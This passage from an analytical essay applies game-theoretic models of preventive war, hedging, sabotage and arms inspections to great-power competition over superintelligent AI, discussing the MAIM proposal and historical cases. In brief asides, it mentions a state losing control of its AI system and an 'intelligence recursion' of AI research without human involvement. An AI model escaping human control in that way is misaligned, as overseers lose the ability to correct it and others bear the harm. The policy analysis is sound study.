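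The running example shows how a late hedge can create this temptation. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning drops to 0.4 for one period before its hedge raises it to 0.58. The rival's chance is then 0.6 during the gap and 0.42 afterwards, so the rival faces a decline of its own. If war would also cost the rival 2, attacking during the gap is worth 4 to it. If the rival expects to get after the gap only what it could secure by fighting then, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 2.98, even if it gets the whole prize during the gap, so it attacks. If it can still dictate terms after the hedge is ready, as in Fearon's model, waiting is worth 6.58 and the rival has no reason to attack.

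The state can make an attack during the gap less tempting by using quick measures while it builds slow ones. Suppose dispersing its existing trucks and deploying decoys keeps its chance of winning at 0.54 until the submarines are ready. An attack during the gap is then worth only 2.6 to the rival, less than the 2.98 it could get by waiting. The order of these measures can therefore matter as much as the final force. If a state announces a new submarine fleet before it has dispersed its trucks, its rival has a reason to attack before the submarines are ready.

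## Deciding when the speed and size of the shift are unknown

A state can put its protective measures in a sensible order only if it knows roughly when the shift will come, and a government watching a new technology rarely does. It has to estimate whether the shift will come at all, how large it will be, when it will arrive, and whether its intelligence services will notice in time to respond. The last estimate matters most, because a state that can count on timely warning does not have to make the other three before deciding against an attack today.

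### How likely the shift has to be

In the running example, suppose that a shift in the next period will leave the declining state with nothing with probability q, and that otherwise the balance of power stays as it is. Waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 if the shift does not come, but only the 1 that the rival concedes this period if it does. On average, waiting is therefore worth at most 4.6 − 3.6q. An attack now is worth 4 whatever q is, so the state does better to attack once q is above about 17 per cent.

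Now suppose the state can buy a hedge for 0.2 that guarantees it a position worth 3 from the next period on, even if the shift comes. The bad outcome is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and waiting is worth 4.4 − 0.9q after subtracting the cost of the hedge. The threshold rises to 44 per cent. If the hedge has only an even chance of working and is worth nothing if it fails, the threshold falls to 18 per cent, barely higher than without a hedge.

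| Chance of the shift | Waiting without a hedge | Waiting with a reliable hedge | Waiting with a hedge that works half the time | Attacking now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.42 | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.18 | 4 |
| 20% | 3.88 | 4.22 | 3.95 | 4 |
| 30% | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.73 | 4 |
| 50% | 2.80 | 3.95 | 3.28 | 4 |

If q is below about 7 per cent, even the reliable hedge costs more than the expected loss it prevents. The unreliable hedge is the best choice only when q is between 15 and 18 per cent. A state that has the unreliable hedge would do better to make it more reliable than to make it protect more. Raising the protected position from 3 to 4, which is everything the state has today, would raise the threshold from 18 to only 22 per cent. Raising the chance that the hedge works from 50 to 90 per cent would raise the threshold to 34 per cent.

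Uncertainty about the size of the shift works in much the same way. In Fearon's model, the decision depends on the expected fall in the state's chance of winning. The state is indifferent between waiting and attacking whether it faces a guaranteed fall of 0.067, a one-in-three chance of a fall of 0.2 or a one-in-six chance of a fall of 0.4. A fall of 0.4 already reduces the value of fighting to zero, so a forecast of an even larger fall does not strengthen the case for an attack unless the state values its survival separately from the prize.

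No formula gives q, the probability of the shift. Friedman observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements in international politics also tend to be the most subjective, and that no known method can reliably predict the outbreak of wars. Well-informed officials might put the chance of the same shift anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent. Without a hedge, the threshold of 17 per cent falls inside that range, so whether the country goes to war depends on whose estimate prevails. With the reliable hedge, the threshold rises to 44 per cent, which is above even the highest estimate, so none of these officials has a reason to attack. A hedge can therefore be worth buying because it makes the decision about war depend less on an uncertain estimate of q.

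### What a warning is worth

Suppose the state will learn in the next period whether the shift is coming, while it can still attack at full strength. It collects 1 now. Next period it attacks if the shift is coming and carries on as before if not, and either course is worth 4 by then. Waiting is worth 4.6, which beats an immediate attack whatever q is, even if the shift is certain. The state still gains by waiting if the rival concedes only part of the prize in the meantime, as long as that share is above 0.4.

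Even an imperfect warning can be useful. If the state has an even chance of noticing the shift in time, the threshold for attacking doubles to 33 per cent. If the chance is five in six, no value of q justifies an attack today. A state that is sure to get the warning can lose some strength and still wait at any q, provided an attack in the next period would be worth at least 3.33. Combining the even chance of warning with the reliable hedge raises the threshold to 89 per cent.

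These figures also show the value of the warning that satellites, spies and inspectors can provide. When q is 10 per cent, fully reliable warning is worth 0.36 to an unprotected state. When q is 17 per cent or more, it is worth 0.6, as much as protection that would cancel the whole shift.

In Fearon's model, the declining state loses nothing by attacking on a false alarm, because peace would have left it with only 4 anyway. Its rival's payoff drops from 6 to 2. The declining state therefore has little incentive to check an alarm carefully, although its rival would want it to. If the declining state expected a better bargain in peacetime, it would share the loss from a mistaken attack and take more care.

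Lack of warning makes war more likely when q, the probability that the danger is real, is high, and less likely when q is low. At a q of 30 per cent, a state that expects good warning attacks in three cases out of ten, while a state that expects none attacks at once in all ten. At 10 per cent, a state without warning waits and there is no war, while a state with warning attacks in the one case in ten where the danger is real. Formal models of hidden weapons programmes reach different conclusions about secrecy partly for this reason, and partly because they make different assumptions about what the rival is hiding.

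### Hiding a programme's existence

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, which governments choose, rather than economic growth, which they mostly do not control. When a state's adversary can see its investment perfectly, their model predicts peace, because the state knows that a dangerous programme would bring a preventive attack and so does not start one. When the state can invest unseen, it may be tempted to build a stronger force in secret and reveal it only once it is complete. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

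In a small game built on the running example, a secret programme would cost the rival 2 and give it the whole prize from the next period on. The rival concedes everything this period whether or not it builds. If the declining state never attacked, the rival would build, since building would be worth 7 to it and restraint only 5.4. If the declining state always attacked, the rival would not build. The only stable pattern is for the rival to build one time in six and the declining state to attack 44 per cent of the time, because neither then gains by changing its odds. Since the declining state cannot tell whether the rival is building, five out of six attacks fall on a rival that is not. If the declining state could see a programme, the rival would not build one and there would be no war.

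A cheaper programme makes this worse. If its cost drops from 2 to 0.5, the declining state attacks 86 per cent of the time, even though the rival builds no more often than before. Bas and Coe (2012) point out in *Arms Diffusion and War* that an earlier version of Debs and Monteiro's model had mixed equilibria like this. The American invasion of Iraq resembles these equilibria, in that Iraq had already abandoned its weapons work.

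Deterrence by transparency depends on a credible threat. A rival that doubts that its adversary would go to war over a laboratory may build openly.

### Hiding how far it has got

A state often knows that a rival has a weapons programme. In the 1940s, the United States knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb but had to guess how close it was. Bas and Coe model that problem. One state already has a new weapon and the other is trying to get it, with some chance of success in each period. Neither state can control that chance, and they cannot enforce an agreement to stop the work.

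War occurs in this model only if the shift is both large and likely. The size of the shift has to exceed the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 0.4 per period in the running example. A fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4 would therefore not cause a war however probable it was, but a fall from 0.6 to zero would if it had more than a one-in-three chance of arriving in the next period. That threshold is double the earlier one of 17 per cent because Bas and Coe assume that the declining state still enjoys the gains from peace after the shift, whereas in Fearon's model the rival gets them.

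A shift can be almost inevitable in the long run and still not justify an attack. Under Fearon's bargaining terms, if the chance of losing everything is 10 per cent in every period, the shift is 88 per cent likely to arrive within twenty periods. Waiting is still worth up to 5.3, because the state can expect to hold the whole prize for several periods first.

Programmes usually get closer to success as they go on, and Bas and Coe show that the case for attacking then grows with time. The declining state may therefore do best to wait. Suppose the rival's chances of success in the next four periods are 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. The state should let the first three periods pass and attack at the start of the fourth, a plan worth 5.1 at the outset compared with 4 for attacking immediately. The rival has a 16 per cent chance of succeeding before then, but even if it does, the state was right to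 take that risk.

This gives the rival a reason to conceal its progress. A state that could follow every step would attack just before the rival succeeded, when the shift was certain, but one that sees nothing has to spread its estimate of when the rival will succeed over many years, and the chance it assigns to any single year may never be high enough to justify a war. Secrecy about progress therefore lowers the temptation to attack at any given moment, while in Debs and Monteiro's model secrecy about whether a program exists raises it. The two findings are compatible because Bas and Coe's watching state has a low estimate for the near future and can wait, whereas Debs and Monteiro allow the rival only one try, so the other state has no better moment to wait for.

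#### The Soviet bomb

American intelligence agencies in the late 1940s expected the first Soviet nuclear test most probably by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. It came in 1949. The agencies had very little information about the Soviet programme and did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American one. Some analysts also believed that the United States controlled the supply of materials for a bomb. Bas and Coe suggest that American leaders were putting off the losses and expense of a preventive war until Soviet success looked closer, and missed their chance.

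Other scholars explain American restraint by the difficulties and dangers of such a war. The United States had demobilised, had few bombs, and would have exposed Western Europe to a Soviet invasion. Many officials also thought that the public would reject an unprovoked attack that killed millions of civilians. Bas and Coe reply that the lack of preparation itself needs explaining, since the United States rearmed within two years once it decided to, and could have done so from 1946. They concede that their model cannot show whether these difficulties and dangers alone would have prevented war. It is hard to tell from outside whether a government held back because it was unprepared or because it was willing to wait. Still, the recorded estimates of 1953 would have made delay seem to carry little risk.

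#### Mistaken wars and unknown technologies

In a later model, from *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), the rival chooses whether to invest, and the other state observes its efforts and progress imperfectly. Without a deal, the observer again waits until success seems imminent. The outcome then depends largely on chance, both in when the programme advances and in when the observer finds out. The model produces surprise successes, crises over suspected progress, and possibly wars against programmes that were further from a bomb than they appeared. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises the result as showing that the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does.

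Better intelligence does not always bring peace in such a setting. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe warn that improved intelligence, missile defence and other measures against proliferation can backfire, so a policy that discourages one would-be nuclear state may encourage another. The low-q case above shows one way this could happen, since a state that would have waited without better intelligence attacks once it has it.

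The rival's assurances carry little information, because it would claim to be making slow progress either way. Inspections can reveal more, though a refusal to admit inspectors does not prove guilt. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) model a state that may lose a lot or fairly little by opening its facilities, and only that state knows which. Its enemy must use imperfect intelligence to decide whether to strike.

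All these models assume that both sides know which technology is coming. Bas and Coe argue that states have less reason to fight over an unknown one. Most inventions change the balance of power only a little, so a government that knows nothing specific about the next one should expect a modest effect. The danger grows when a weapon's effects are familiar and its spread is predictable. In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Maori tribes that had acquired muskets from European traders attacked tribes that had none. Bas and Coe read these wars as preventive, because the armed tribes could see what muskets did and expected European ships to bring them to the other tribes soon.

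Bas and Coe also find that states may fight before either has the weapon, if one fears war will follow as soon as somebody gets it. Their example is the Six-Day War of 1967. Some recent historians think Israel struck partly because it expected Egypt to attack its nuclear programme, but others dispute this, and Bas and Coe do not claim to settle the matter.

### Information in technology races

Secrecy can also make states reckless without causing a war. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each can put effort into safety, but this slows it down. If the winner has been careless, a disaster may harm both. They consider three cases, in which each state knows neither state's abilities, only its own, or both.

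When both sides' abilities are revealed, states that are far apart compete less hard, but states that are nearly even cut corners to win. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. In the model, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 99 per cent chance when it is 50. Open information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races.

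Their model contains no option to attack, so a declining state can draw only limited lessons from it. In the model, a state that learns it is hopelessly behind relaxes, because racing harder would not help. If it could also bomb its rival's laboratories, it might do so on learning the same thing. The danger of overestimating a rival still applies when attack is possible. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing towards the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

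A state that is behind has another dangerous option, which is to deploy its own technology before learning how to control it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard will take this gamble when it is close to the leader in capability and the two are bitter adversaries. When relations are less hostile, or the laggard is much less capable, it holds back unless it catches up. A hedge that makes losing the race less terrible might therefore reduce the temptation to gamble as well as to attack.

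### Waiting to learn or acting before it is too late

Advocates of patience argue that a government can reverse a decision to wait but cannot undo a war. Advocates of early action reply that a state that loses everything can no longer change course. Each argument holds only under certain assumptions.

The argument for patience holds only if the state will learn something useful while it can still act. If it will have that warning, waiting is the better choice whatever the value of q. Otherwise, a decision to wait can be as irreversible as a decision to attack, because the state discovers its mistake only when it is too late to act. The choice then depends again on the thresholds of 17, 18 or 44 per cent.

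The argument for early action depends on how the state values survival and whether attacking is safe. So far, we have assumed that a state that loses everything loses only the prize. Suppose instead that its destruction would bring a further loss of 100, at today's value, and that the terms of peace stay the same if no shift comes. The table gives the probability above which attacking is better than waiting.

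| Protection while waiting | Survival not valued separately | The shift could destroy the state, but a lost war could not | The shift or a lost war would destroy the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17% | 0.6% | 39% |
| Hedge that works half the time | 18% | 0.8% | 77% |
| Reliable hedge | 44% | 44% | Never |

The argument from a small chance of ruin depends on the assumption in the middle column, that only waiting can destroy the state. Under that assumption, a probability of less than 1 per cent is enough to justify a war. But the declining state has a 40 per cent chance of losing that war. If defeat would also destroy it, the threshold without a hedge rises to 39 per cent. The more highly the state values survival, the closer the threshold gets to 40 per cent, where waiting and fighting are equally likely to destroy it. A state that values survival above everything else should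 therefore choose whichever option is less likely to destroy it, which could be either war or waiting.

The unreliable hedge was hardly worthwhile when only the prize was at stake, because the 0.2 the state gave up for it cancelled most of the benefit. It looks much better when the state's existence is at stake, because that sacrifice is trivial compared with halving the chance of destruction.

The same comparison applies to a limited raid on a nuclear-armed rival. If q is 10 per cent and the raid works half the time, it removes 5 percentage points of risk. The raid would therefore leave the state less likely to survive if the chance of a devastating nuclear response were above 5 per cent.

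A small danger can still favour attack if it lasts long enough. A 5 per cent risk in each period adds up to about 40 per cent over ten periods, enough to match a 40 per cent chance of losing a war. A state that cared only about survival and expected the risk to last indefinitely would have reason to fight at once, provided that victory removed the risk for good. A hedge that cut the risk to 2.5 per cent per period would let the state wait about twice as long before running the same total risk, and in that time the rival's programme might fail or its government might change.

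## Weighing the options between protection and war: sabotage, agreements and reassurance

A state whose hedge will not be ready in time can try to slow its rival down by sabotaging the programme it fears or negotiating limits on it. The rival can help by making its own future conduct less frightening. Some of these measures could replace a hedge, some only buy time to finish one, and some interfere with it.

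### Slowing the rival down

Raids, cyberattacks and covert sabotage can damage a rising state's prospects without amounting to war. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, argues that this low-level conflict, or "hassling", can avert a preventive war, although academics had tended to view it as destabilising. If hassling keeps each drop in the declining state's strength small enough, the rising state can still offer it terms better than war.

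In the running example, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to drop from 0.6 to 0.4 in one period. Suppose that sabotage can limit each drop to 0.05 but reduces the state's payoff by 0.1 per period. If the rival concedes the whole prize in the first period, waiting is worth 4.05, slightly more than the 4 from attacking. The state must continue the sabotage for three periods, after which the remaining shift is small enough for the rival to complete without provoking a war.

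The rival has good reason to tolerate the sabotage. Even if this lowers its payoff by 0.2 per period and the rival concedes just enough to prevent an attack, it ends up with about 5.2, compared with 2 if the state attacked.

The margin is thin, however. With a drop of 0.05 per period, the state can spend at most 0.15 on sabotage in the first period. The rival also has to make large concessions to a government that is wrecking its laboratories. If public anger stopped it from conceding more than 0.7 of the prize, waiting would be worth only 3.75 and the state would attack. The rival might also escalate to a war on its own terms, which would leave the state with 3 instead of 4. A chance of about 5 per cent that this happens in the first period would make an immediate attack the better choice.

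Used this way, hassling gives the state time to build a hedge. A submarine fleet that arrives two periods after a sudden shift will not prevent an attack, but the same fleet could arrive before a slowed shift was complete. If the state relied on sabotage instead of a hedge, it would have to keep up the sabotage for as long as the rival kept trying to build. The United States tried something similar when it contained Iraq in the 1990s, and after about a decade it went to war anyway.

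In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram finds that a better ability to hassle can also lead to worse outcomes because of how the rising state reacts. He assumes that only the declining state knows how well it can hassle, so the rising state has to guess how fast it can grow without provoking a response. Outcomes could worsen, for example, if a rival that used to hold back for fear of war presses on once it expects only sabotage. The declining state then has to counter a programme that the fear of war would have prevented.

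In *Hassling as Money Burning*, Liu (2021) asks why states tolerate low-level fighting that is damaging and settles nothing. He argues that fighting that might continue after a larger war reduces what the victor would win, so the declining state has less to gain by starting one, even if the fighting doesn't slow anyone's growth. In the running example, if the fighting took away a tenth of the winner's prize, an attack would be worth 3.4 instead of 4. Keeping the peace this way does damage of its own, so it makes sense only if the alternative is a more damaging war.

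### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The sabotage could range from covertly interfering with a model's training to physically attacking data centres. They expected the threat to stabilise the race, because no state would bid for dominance if it knew that its rivals would cripple the attempt. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

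Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superintelligence might develop weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence, and that its rivals could not trust a promise to use them only for peaceful ends. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem. Rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of its system. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They think it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

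They argue that sabotage is feasible because the most advanced models need data centres that are too large and too hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To make the standoff safer, they want states to agree on a ladder of responses that starts with minor interference, keep talking about which activities would provoke sabotage, and open their projects to inspection. They also want states to avoid hardening their AI facilities in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

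Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, though by the usual definitions it is prevention. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They meant the comparison to be encouraging, but they made it in September 2025, and the second war against Iran five months later makes it less so.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which worked because both sides' weapons could survive a first strike. MAIM depends instead on both sides' AI programmes remaining vulnerable to one.

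### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr criticised MAIM in a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. One of their objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well carry on and hope the threat isn't carried out.

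This overlooks what the rival spends before it is sabotaged. Suppose that, in the running example, a project would cost the rival 2 and give it the whole prize from the next period on. If sabotage would stop the project but do no other harm, the rival gives up once sabotage has more than a 44 per cent chance of succeeding. If the project costs only 0.5, that chance has to be above 86 per cent. The objection is therefore stronger for AI than for most weapons, because a company can use its data centres for ordinary business even if the rival stops short of superintelligence, so the bid for dominance adds less to the total cost.

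MAIM also depends on the premise that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. Wildeford lists this premise first in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, but he and Oscar Delaney doubted it because American and Chinese capabilities seemed to be only months apart. They also doubted that MAIM could be as reliable as nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim might not know who had attacked it.

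Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because the prospect of losing a project deters a rival regardless of who causes the loss. That is true of sabotage severe enough to stop the project. But they also want minor sabotage to warn a rival that it is going too far, and the rival cannot understand the warning unless it knows who carried out the sabotage and why. It might mistake a failed training run for a software fault, or blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

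Critics also argue that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating an intelligence recursion as the red line. David Abecassis objected that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short a time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that vague red lines can also deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has yet shut down the American power grid.

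One weakness of the comparison is that everyone would notice a national blackout, but a laboratory can automate its research gradually and out of sight. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Even with perfect observation, governments would find it hard to judge when to attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. Supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, and there is no obvious point at which that gap becomes large enough to justify an attack.

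If the signs are ambiguous, mistakes are likely. Rehman and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Suppose each of two states has a 5 per cent chance in any period of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the line. Over ten periods, the chance of at least one needless attack is 64 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. They are right that poor intelligence would cause trouble under any policy, but a government that has prepared for sabotage and announced that it will use it is more likely to act on a false alarm than one that relies on its hedge.

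The threat may also weaken with time. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals reacted could block any later attack. Present security weaknesses may not last either. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state which hardened its programme would have less to spend on research and would reveal its belligerent intentions. But a state that only feared sabotage would harden its programme too, so its rivals could learn little about its intentions from this.

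Even Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, present it as temporary, hoping it will hold for some years until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. MAIM is compatible with a nuclear hedge, since a state can keep its submarines hidden while leaving its data centres exposed. But it conflicts with a hedge that protects the AI sector itself, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend in their Rideout strategy.

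### What the rising state can do

A rising state can also act to prevent an attack. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the state's options into protecting its AI programme, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring its rival.

Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, which gives the declining state more reason to hedge. But if the rising state will finish hardening its laboratories in two years, a rival considering sabotage also has a reason to act before then.

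Threats of retaliation may look cheaper to a country that already pays for powerful armed forces. They are credible against a large attack, since even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening, but much less so against a minor one. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not help, because a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy a better one. If the rising state announces exactly what would trigger retaliation, its rival can safely do anything just short of that. A rival that expects to remain anonymous may not fear retaliation, although an attack small enough to conceal will often do less damage.

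Reassurance works by making peace look better than an attack. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war because its prospects without one seemed so bad. The United States could offer to develop AI jointly with China or to be more open about its own plans, or even leave some of its AI infrastructure exposed. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He warns that reputations change slowly, and that when a state's words and actions conflict, foreign governments will judge it by its actions.

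These approaches interfere with each other. A state cannot both fully protect its laboratories and leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion, but it also gives the rival more means of attack. Forces that can retaliate can also be used to start a war. Mueller finds fewer drawbacks in better methods of tracing attacks and in most kinds of resilience.

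He also advises a leading state not to exaggerate how much AGI will increase its military power, because a rival's decision to attack depends on what its leaders believe. Governments may find this advice hard to follow, since AI companies have strong incentives to make such claims to investors.

### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every contest of power indefinitely.

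Two difficulties recur in their analysis. One is that a sacrifice that seems large today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. The other is that intentions change. A government may promise sincerely, then lose an election or become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

Because of this, many of the usual ways to show good faith fail. A peaceful state might try to prove its sincerity by spending money on something that an aggressive state would not think worth the price. But an aggressive state that expected to dominate the world would pay the same price to avoid an attack before it gained its advantage. After that, the money already spent would give it no reason to hold back.

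In Patell and Guest's model, a promise restrains an aggressive state only if breaking it would hurt the state at least as much as domination would benefit it. Damage to the state's reputation is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer have the power to punish the breach.

A deposit with a third party, known as an escrow, could discourage the rival from going back on an agreement. In the running example, even if the declining state gets the whole prize now, it will accept peace only if it can expect a position worth 3.33 from the next period on. Once the rival is stronger, it would normally concede only 2. If conceding only 2 meant forfeiting a deposit of 1.33, the rival would gain nothing by it.

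The third party would have to keep the deposit for as long as the rival had its advantage, since a rival that got the deposit back could break its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might keep a large number of AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. They admit that the right amount would be hard to set, and that a dominant United States might take the chips back by force.

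Two other speculative mechanisms would build the restraint into machines:

- Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They would have to make up a large enough share of the arsenal, and neither side should be able to trick them. A missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace would be easier to design than one that has to judge who started a war.
- Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets, such as military data centres, if there was credible evidence that the United States had struck first. A false alarm could be disastrous for the United States.

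For the near future, Patell and Guest propose more modest steps. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how a system should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and limit the secrecy of programmes that develop weapons with AI. Congress could demand more say over first strikes, though it would need to draft the law carefully. One past bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

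None of these steps would satisfy an adversary that was sure of both American dominance and American hostility. Most governments will be less certain. They may doubt that AI can give any state such an advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. In the running example, an unprotected state attacks if its chance of losing everything is above 17 per cent. Suppose it thinks each of these three conditions has a 60 per cent chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The combined chance is about 22 per cent, so it attacks. If American restraint lowers only its estimate of hostility, to 40 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 14 per cent and it waits.

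Partial reassurance can therefore be enough, but only while the other doubts remain. If the state became certain that the United States would get the advantage, it would stay at peace only if its estimate of the chance that the United States is hostile were below 17 per cent. A reliable hedge would raise that threshold to 44 per cent, so the state in this example would not need any reassurance. A promise of restraint is a poor replacement for such a hedge because the rival can withdraw it, but it is more useful while the state is still building the hedge.

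Mazarr combines restraint with protection in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would gather better intelligence on the other's progress. The United States would also keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. The strategy centres on resilience, which includes dispersing and defending AI facilities and preparing the rest of society for AI-enabled terrorist attacks or failures of control.

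The proposal depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and unevenly across different fields. If he is right, the danger of preventive war is already lower, because rivals can bargain over each small shift. If progress is sudden, promises not to attack would be hardest to keep just when they were needed. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change the calculation, though he says that neither government seems to expect one. His emphasis on resilience is still a better precaution against being wrong than MAIM would be, because dispersed facilities and secure infrastructure are useful whether progress is gradual or sudden. However, continued investment could weaken the reassurance, because China might see it as an attempt to get ahead.

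### Inspections that help an attacker

Restraint and agreed limits would be easier to trust if the other side could check them. But inspectors who learn enough to detect cheating may also learn which targets to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2020) examined this tension between transparency and security in arms control, and Vaynman and Volpe apply it to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

In the running example, suppose the rival agrees not to build a weapon that would give it the whole prize from the next period on, but the state fears the rival will cheat. Inspections have an even chance of catching the cheating in time for the state to attack at full strength, but they may also reveal where the rival keeps its forces, which would improve the state's odds in a war.

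| Inspections | Chance of winning a war | Value of attacking now | Chance of cheating above which the state attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 4 | 17% |
| Reveal only cheating | 0.6 | 4 | 33% |
| Reveal some military secrets | 0.7 | 5 | 22% |
| Reveal many military secrets | 0.8 | 6 | 15% |

Inspections that reveal too much make the state quicker to attack than it would be without inspections. They also hurt the rival even if there is no war. If they raise the value of an attack from 4 to 5, the rival has to concede at least 50% of the prize in every period to prevent one, instead of 40%. A rival that expects this may refuse inspections even if it has no intention of cheating. Iran has given the threat of further American attacks as a reason for refusing inspections.

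Vaynman and Volpe argue that nuclear inspections have usually been tolerable because an inspector at a power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors checking an AI agreement might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system, which could expose both military weaknesses and commercial secrets. They conclude that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, where the dangers of transparency inevitably outweigh the benefits of restraint.

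"Inevitably" seems too strong, because some checks reveal much less than others. If large data centres are as hard to hide as Hendrycks and Khoja say, a country gives away little by confirming where they are. An agreement could limit the number of advanced chips at each site without letting inspectors see what the chips were doing.

Such a check would still not show whether a permitted data centre was training a dangerous system, or rule out a secret data centre elsewhere. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret sites might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. That would be much more intrusive, though it might not require anyone to reveal a model's design.

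Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example by requiring different hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Clearer markings would make military AI easier to monitor and could spare civilian data centres in a war. But an attacker could also use them to identify the most important systems. They would do less to reduce the danger MAIM is meant to address, because a general-purpose model could pose that danger before anyone had built it into a weapon.

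An agreement that reliably limited the source of the power shift could replace a hedge. One that covers only chips and known sites is more likely to gain time, because it makes rapid growth harder to conceal and gives the declining state more warning. Inspectors should not have access to anything the hedge relies on keeping secret. For example, they could count missile trucks in their garrisons without making a mobile force less safe, but following the trucks to their hiding places would destroy the force's protection.

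## Checking the judgement against history, experiments and war games

If a hedge can make an attack unnecessary, leaders who thought they had an adequate one should have attacked less often than leaders who saw none. Five twentieth-century decisions fit this expectation, at least superficially.

| Decision | Shift that leaders feared | Protection they had or considered | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
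| Germany, 1914 | Russia's army would be much stronger in about three years | A larger army and a weak ally, which leaders thought would not be enough | Went to war |
| Japan, 1941 | Dwindling oil and a growing American fleet | Fuel reserves that were running out | Went to war |
| United States and the Soviet Union, to 1954 | Soviet atomic and then thermonuclear weapons | Rearmament, a larger arsenal and allies | Rejected preventive war |
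| United States and China, 1963–64 | China's first nuclear weapon | Nuclear superiority, conventional forces and promises to Asian allies | Let the test go ahead |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A growing Chinese arsenal | A far larger arsenal and troops on the border | Threatened China, then negotiated |

The cases also differ in other ways. The three governments that held back were all considering war in the nuclear age, against opponents too large to conquer easily. Their officials' writings from the time are better evidence of how much the hedge mattered.

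### Germany and Japan

German leaders in 1914 could have prepared to defend themselves against a stronger Russia instead of attacking before it was ready. They did not think defence would work, partly because of what Van Evera calls the cult of the offensive, a belief across Europe that attackers had the advantage. If attacking is easy, a neighbour's growth is more dangerous and fortifications look like poor protection.

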